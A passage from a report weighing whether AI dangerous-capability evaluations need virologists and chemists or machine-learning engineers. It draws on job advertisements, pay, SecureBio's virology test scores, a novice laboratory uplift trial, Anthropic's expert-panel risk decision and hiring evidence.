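The institute's expression of interest lists no machine-learning requirement, but this is weaker evidence than the virologist's advertisement because it is a general invitation with almost no requirements of any kind. The team also measures how well models work on their own and how well they do AI research, and a machine-learning background would presumably help with that. The institute has also kept the two professions separate, as the Effective Altruism Opportunities Board lists separate jobs for a "Software Engineer" and a "Cyber Security Engineer" on the team.

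OpenAI wants its *Researcher, Frontier Cybersecurity Risks* to have experience with deep learning and with transformers, the type of neural network behind current language models. It also looks for familiarity with several methods of training them and significant experience building systems that prevent abuse. It describes background knowledge of cybersecurity as "nice to have".

The daily work explains this, because the researcher builds protections into OpenAI's products to prevent, detect and stop misuse for cyberattacks. These protections have to work quickly and keep up as usage grows, without making the model much less useful or intruding too far on users' privacy. The researcher tests them against new kinds of attack, but colleagues who specialise in threats help predict what attackers will do. This is a safeguards job, so it doesn't show that measuring a model's hacking ability takes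 a machine-learning researcher.

A security specialist who programs well could therefore apply to the British team without retraining, but would need it for OpenAI's post. Some disagreement remains over elicitation, since knowing how to attack a network doesn't teach anyone how to get the best performance out of a model. But a programmer can start experimenting with scaffolds straight away, which a bench scientist usually can't do.

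### What the pay shows

If employers paid much more for machine-learning skill, that would suggest they find it scarcer or more valuable.

| Post | Programming or machine learning | Subject knowledge | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Frontier Cybersecurity Risks | Deep learning and model training | Nice to have | $380,000–$500,000 |
| OpenAI, Frontier Biological and Chemical Risks | Machine-learning engineering or another technical field | None listed | $295,000–$445,000 |
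| Anthropic, Biological Safety Research Scientist | Programming required, machine learning preferred | Life-science PhD or equivalent | $300,000–$320,000 |
| SecureBio, Senior Software Engineer | At least 5 years in software | None listed | $180,000–$245,000 |
| SecureBio, Software Engineer | 1–2 years in software | Preferred | $70,000–$115,000 |
| AI Security Institute, Biological Models | Strong machine learning and Python | Computational biology | £65,000–£145,000 |
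| AI Security Institute, Cyber and Autonomous Systems | Software engineering or security expertise | Security expertise or software engineering | £65,000–£145,000 |

OpenAI's biological and chemical risks researcher earns about 55% more than its biosafety specialist, based on the midpoints of their pay ranges and Axios's report of the researcher's pay. Yet OpenAI asks for at least eight years of CBRN experience from the specialist and sets no minimum for the researcher.

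The two jobs may still be at different levels. OpenAI does not list a level for either, and the specialist's pay range is wide enough to cover several. The specialist belongs to a team that investigates abuse and can work remotely in the United States, which may lower the bottom of the range. Pay also depends on what people could earn elsewhere. A machine-learning engineer can take an offer from almost any large technology company, while a biosafety specialist's alternative is often a university or a public laboratory, so OpenAI would have to pay the engineer more even if it valued the two equally.

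Pay can depend more on the employer than on the skill. SecureBio pays its senior engineer at most $245,000, the minimum for Anthropic's chemical weapons specialist. Britain's AI Security Institute comes closest to a fair comparison, because its virologist and its biological-models researcher work in the same team and have the same pay scale at every grade. At the top grade, almost half of the £145,000 in pay is a "technical allowance", which the virologist also receives.

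## What the evidence says on the points in dispute

Job advertisements and salaries show what employers want, but employers can be wrong about what they need. There is better evidence on whether expert judgement changes an evaluation's findings and on how AI progress affects the value of each skill. The evidence on whether virologists and chemists get hired is thin.

### What virologists contributed to a virology test

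The best-documented case of specialists building a test is SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, from April 2025. According to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, it recruited virologists with at least a year of graduate research experience, and nearly six years on average. It found many of them through conversations at the American Society of Virology's annual meeting. The 68 experts submitted more than 500 questions from their own laboratory work, each describing an experiment and asking what had gone wrong or what to do next. Other experts reviewed and edited the questions double-blind, and SecureBio dropped any that non-experts could answer with a web search. That left 322 questions, 221 of them with an image. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025) gives the number of virologists as 57, and the reason for the difference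 is unclear.

More than a third of the questions that working virologists wrote were dropped, so a virologist writing alone would probably produce a poor test. The expert baseline also suggests this. Virologists averaged only 22.1% on questions from the areas they had named as their own. SecureBio had expected individual experts to find the answers a few of their colleagues had agreed on more often.

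The scoring makes the experts look worse than they are. In the multiple-response format, each question lists several statements, and a test-taker must pick every correct one and no incorrect ones. If a question has five statements and errors are independent, someone who judges 74% of statements correctly will get about 22% of questions right, and someone who judges 88% correctly will get about 53%. A moderate difference in knowledge can therefore produce a large difference in scores.

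Models first outscored the median virologist in February 2024 and now lead by a wide margin. Later scores come from SecureBio's pre-release assessment of GPT-5.5, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), in which the AI company Reflection compared 13 publicly downloadable models. Reflection used the text-only part of a revised test, released in July 2026 with 279 questions.

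| Test-taker | Version of the test | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Expert virologists | Original, in their own specialities | 22.1% |
| OpenAI o3, 2025 | Original | 43.8% |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | Original | 52.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | Anthropic's updated set-up | 58% |
| Expert virologists | Revised, text only | 21.1% |
| GLM-5.2, best of the 13 downloadable models | Revised, text only | 56.4% |

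Engineering also affects these scores. When Anthropic updated its set-up to handle newer models' settings, Claude Opus 5 fell from 59% to 55% and Claude Mythos 5 rose from 56% to 59%, which reversed their ranking. Anthropic does not consider the differences meaningful, and they are small compared with the gap between models and virologists. But anyone ranking the two models would have needed to know about the software.

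None of this evidence isolates the effect of expert judgement, because nobody seems to have given the same models a virology test written by engineers. The specialists' regrading of the petunia plans is still the most direct evidence. To settle the question, engineers could write a second set of questions on the same topics with a model's help. Researchers could then see which set better predicts whether a model's advice works in the laboratory.

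### Why high scores and weak laboratory results can both be true

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest laboratory trial so far, in which models helped novices much less than the test scores would suggest. The trial randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work with the internet alone or with the internet and the leading models of mid-2025. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The core tasks were to keep cells alive, assemble DNA and produce a modified virus. Four of the 77 people with models completed all three, as did five of the 76 without.

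The difference was not statistically significant, but the trial was unlikely to detect a modest effect. The researchers had planned for completion rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them, but so few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. People with models did somewhat better at cell culture (69% against 55%), and more of them reached 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked. A later analysis that pooled the tasks estimated that models made success about 1.4 times as likely on a typical task. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, which includes both a moderate hindrance and a large benefit.

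The AI Security Institute was more positive in its trends report. It reported that novices in internal studies could succeed at hard laboratory tasks when they had a model, and that those who used it more were more likely to succeed. However, the report gives no figures for this and mentions no comparison group. In cell culture, Hong and colleagues found no significant link between how much people used the models and whether they succeeded.

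For planning on paper, the institute reports that non-experts with a model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol, compared with a group that had only the internet. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, for example, about 54% of the group with models would have.

The models helped people a lot with writing a plan and perhaps a little with carrying it out. This is partly because an expert who writes a test question has already picked out the relevant details and put them in the right terms, while a novice has to notice those details and then recognise a bad answer. In the trial, models often gave wrong DNA sequences and reagents for the assembly task, and people who relied on the models requested the correct materials no more often than the control group. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, presumably because it is easier to learn what healthy cells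 look like by seeing them.

A laboratory project also requires success at several steps in a row. Suppose a novice has a 50% chance at each of four steps, and so finishes about 6% of the time. If a model's help guarantees success at one step, the novice finishes 12.5% of the time. The model would score very well on a test of that step, but a trial the size of Hong's would probably not detect the improvement in how often novices finish.

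SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* ranks evidence from weakest to strongest as theoretical arguments, tests of models, laboratory uplift studies, and real incidents, though nobody wants to wait for an incident. A well-powered uplift study costs millions of dollars and may be out of date within months. A test costs tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars to develop and much less to rerun. A low score can also help rule out a danger, provided the model's abilities were elicited well, which still depends on engineers.

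SecureBio suggests connecting the two kinds of study by recording where a model misled people in the laboratory, then checking whether it also fails written questions about the same step. If it does, a cheap written test could replace some of the expensive trials. This work would require someone who recognises the laboratory mistake and someone who can turn it into a repeatable test. It would also do much to clarify what a high score means, which Mueller and Donoughe (2026) still called an open question in *2025 in Review*.

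Before the trial, subject specialists and practised forecasters predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the model group would finish. Both figures were far too high. Cell culture, however, turned out easier than expected, despite its reputation for depending on tacit knowledge. Specialists are essential for designing such a trial, but their predictions are a poor substitute for running it.

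### A risk decision that relied on expert ratings

In September 2026, Anthropic had to decide whether Claude Mythos 5.1 could replace the rare specialists a well-resourced team would need to develop a new chemical or biological weapon. A high score on the virology test would not show that it could, because earlier models had outscored the experts on that test without being judged able to replace them. Anthropic therefore relied heavily on panels of internal and external experts, who worked with the model and rated its help from 0 to 4.

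The biologists gave a median rating of 2, meaning that the model saves an expert meaningful time. Two chemists found it comparable to a knowledgeable expert, while a third gave it 0. No expert has yet rated one of Anthropic's models at 4, the level of a world-leading specialist. Reviewers found errors of a factor of ten or more, and figures that turned out to be guesses. The company concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold, citing weak original ideas, poor strategic judgement and mistakes that take significant expertise to catch. An engineer working without domain experts would have been unlikely to find those mistakes.

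This is good evidence that expert judgement can shape a finding. That judgement had less effect on the release, because Anthropic still restricted the model's help with dual-use biology (research that could serve good or harmful ends), as it had for the previous model.

*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment on the forum LessWrong, agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence insufficient. It estimated that fewer than ten experts may have taken part, and objected that Anthropic had disclosed no independent check of its chemical and biological findings. It also suspected poor elicitation in one automated test, where it estimated that human participants had two to ten times the model's resources. These criticisms imply a need for both more experts and better engineering.

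The case also supports the complaint in *Mind the Chemical Gap* that evaluators treat chemistry as a part of biology. All the automated tests in Anthropic's chemical and biological risk assessment concern biology. For chemistry, the published evidence is essentially the ratings of three people, one of whom disagreed completely with the other two, so a fourth chemist might have helped more than another virology benchmark.

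Olivia Shoemaker has argued that scientists need to work with operational specialists, who understand how an attacker would organise and carry out a plan. The system card gives some support for this. Expert reviewers called the model very strong at operational tradecraft and logistics, but when Anthropic's STEM fellows tried to design a plan with it, the results were only marginally feasible, partly because of gaps in operational considerations. A virologist's praise for a model's logistics deserves less weight than their view of its virology. An evaluator could measure how much operational specialists add by having panels with and without them rate the same plans.

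### What AI progress does to each skill

Coding agents should help domain experts most in the areas where the experts are weakest. The AI Security Institute reports that the best models almost never completed software tasks that would take a person an hour in late 2023, but did so more than 40% of the time by mid-2025. They have improved a great deal since. A virologist who couldn't write a program to run 300 questions two years ago can now ask an agent to write one.

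Elicitation may also be getting easier. On one set of software problems, the best external scaffolds raised success rates by almost 40% in late 2024. The gap narrowed in the institute's later results, but the institute could not tell whether scaffolds had become less important or the problems had become too easy. Even with a coding agent, it is still hard for a virologist to know when a program that runs smoothly has produced a meaningless score.

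AI progress also threatens the domain expert's most common task, writing questions. Cai (2025) said in *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals* that models had "pretty much saturated" many biology tests. SecureBio found that GPT-5.5 scored 53% on World Class Biology, its set of 96 problems meant to require rare expertise. Biologists with PhDs average less than 15% on it.

In *When AI outgrows our best scientists*, Donoughe explains the difficulty from his experience running SecureBio's AI group. Once models know more than the best experts, those experts can no longer write reliable answer keys. He also thinks scientists overestimate how hard it is to put their knowledge into words, so tacit knowledge matters less than many believe. He spent 16 years as a research biologist, so this view goes against his own profession's interest, but his post gives no data for it.

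As a remedy, he proposes that evaluators ask a model to predict the result of an experiment that nobody has done, and then do the experiment. This requires biologists who can choose a revealing experiment and run it properly. The method does not work for judging new ideas or research directions, whose value may take years to become clear.

One exercise in Anthropic's system card comes close to testing the division of labour directly. It paired each of five PhD biologists with an expert in using language models, and gave the pairs 16 hours to devise a defence against a hypothetical crop disease. Two of the biologists specialised in plant disease and three were general microbiologists. The specialists' teams scored slightly higher overall, but graders could not reliably tell the two groups' submissions apart, and the best generalist team beat one specialist team on every measure. The specialists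 still noticed technical details that the model missed.

Five teams are far too few to prove anything, but the result is encouraging for biologists without machine-learning skills, who can evidently do good work alongside a colleague who has them. Narrow specialists have less reason to be encouraged, since a generalist with a good model may be nearly as useful.

Models remain weak at judgement, which gives both kinds of expert some protection. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Epoch AI, November 2026) found that none of six recent models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task drawn from its own work. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work, a concern if they are to grade other models. Epoch did not study weapons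 risk, but Anthropic's reviewers similarly complained that Mythos 5.1 rarely had new ideas and kept returning to the same design.

SecureBio's assessment of GPT-5.5 shows what expert work may look like once written tests are no longer enough. Three SecureBio staff with PhDs and a combined 36 years of hands-on laboratory experience spent about 22 hours questioning the model. In one conversation, it proposed a series of experiments that largely matched a real, unpublished study, which only someone who knew of the study could have recognized. In another, the model misread a paper and defended its mistake until the expert pointed it out.

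AI progress probably favours domain experts who can design experiments and question a model closely, and hurts those who would mainly write exam questions. It also seems to lower the value of routine programming, but less clearly lowers the value of engineers who can tell when a test has failed. To compare the professions fairly, researchers could plant faults in an evaluation, some in the biology and some in the software. Three teams would then look for them: virologists with coding agents, engineers who could ask a model about virology, and a team with both professions. If the mixed team found many more faults than the others, that would show that AI cannot yet replace either profession.

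### Who has actually got in

The clearest examples of people who changed fields come from SecureBio. Donoughe was a postdoctoral researcher in biology when the organisation approached him in February 2024. He later directed its AI group and has since left for RAND to work on emergency preparedness. His successor, Jasper Götting, trained as a bench virologist and then worked on equipment to prevent pandemics. He joined SecureBio in the spring of 2024 to help lead the Virology Capabilities Test.

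Donoughe and Götting both rose quickly from biology to senior posts in AI evaluation, but neither is a perfect example of an outsider entering the field. Donoughe's research had included computational modelling, and Götting had already moved into biosecurity. They also joined when the programme was new and had few established candidates to choose from. Götting, the virologist in charge, has plenty of technical help from the group's other leaders, who include a computational scientist, a biologist who is also an engineer, and a head of engineering.

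Mueller and Donoughe report that SecureBio's AI team has since grown, tripling in 2025 and deepening its expertise in virology, machine learning, software engineering and policy. They do not say how many of the new staff came from each field, or how many had already worked with AI. SecureBio does employ experienced laboratory scientists for this work, including the three PhDs who questioned GPT-5.5.

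Many more specialists have contributed without changing careers. The 68 who wrote questions for the virology test outnumber all the career changers who can be identified by name, and some joined after a conversation at a conference. Writing questions is a realistic way for a working virologist to try the field, but nothing published shows how often it leads to a job.

Studies of job-seekers do not supply the missing evidence. The interviews in *New talent is coming to AI safety* are only a rough guide to jobs for domain experts in AI evaluation. A study on the Effective Altruism Forum covered 13 mid-career entrants with an average of 15 years' experience. That sample is too small to estimate a success rate, and it leaves out people who tried to enter the field and failed.

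The data on hiring are poor. Public accounts show that a biologist can move into AI evaluation, but most concern one biosecurity organisation, and they rarely cover people who tried and failed. There is even less information about chemists. Employers could resolve much of the uncertainty by publishing, for each evaluation post, how many domain experts applied, how many were hired, and how much programming or machine learning the successful ones already knew.
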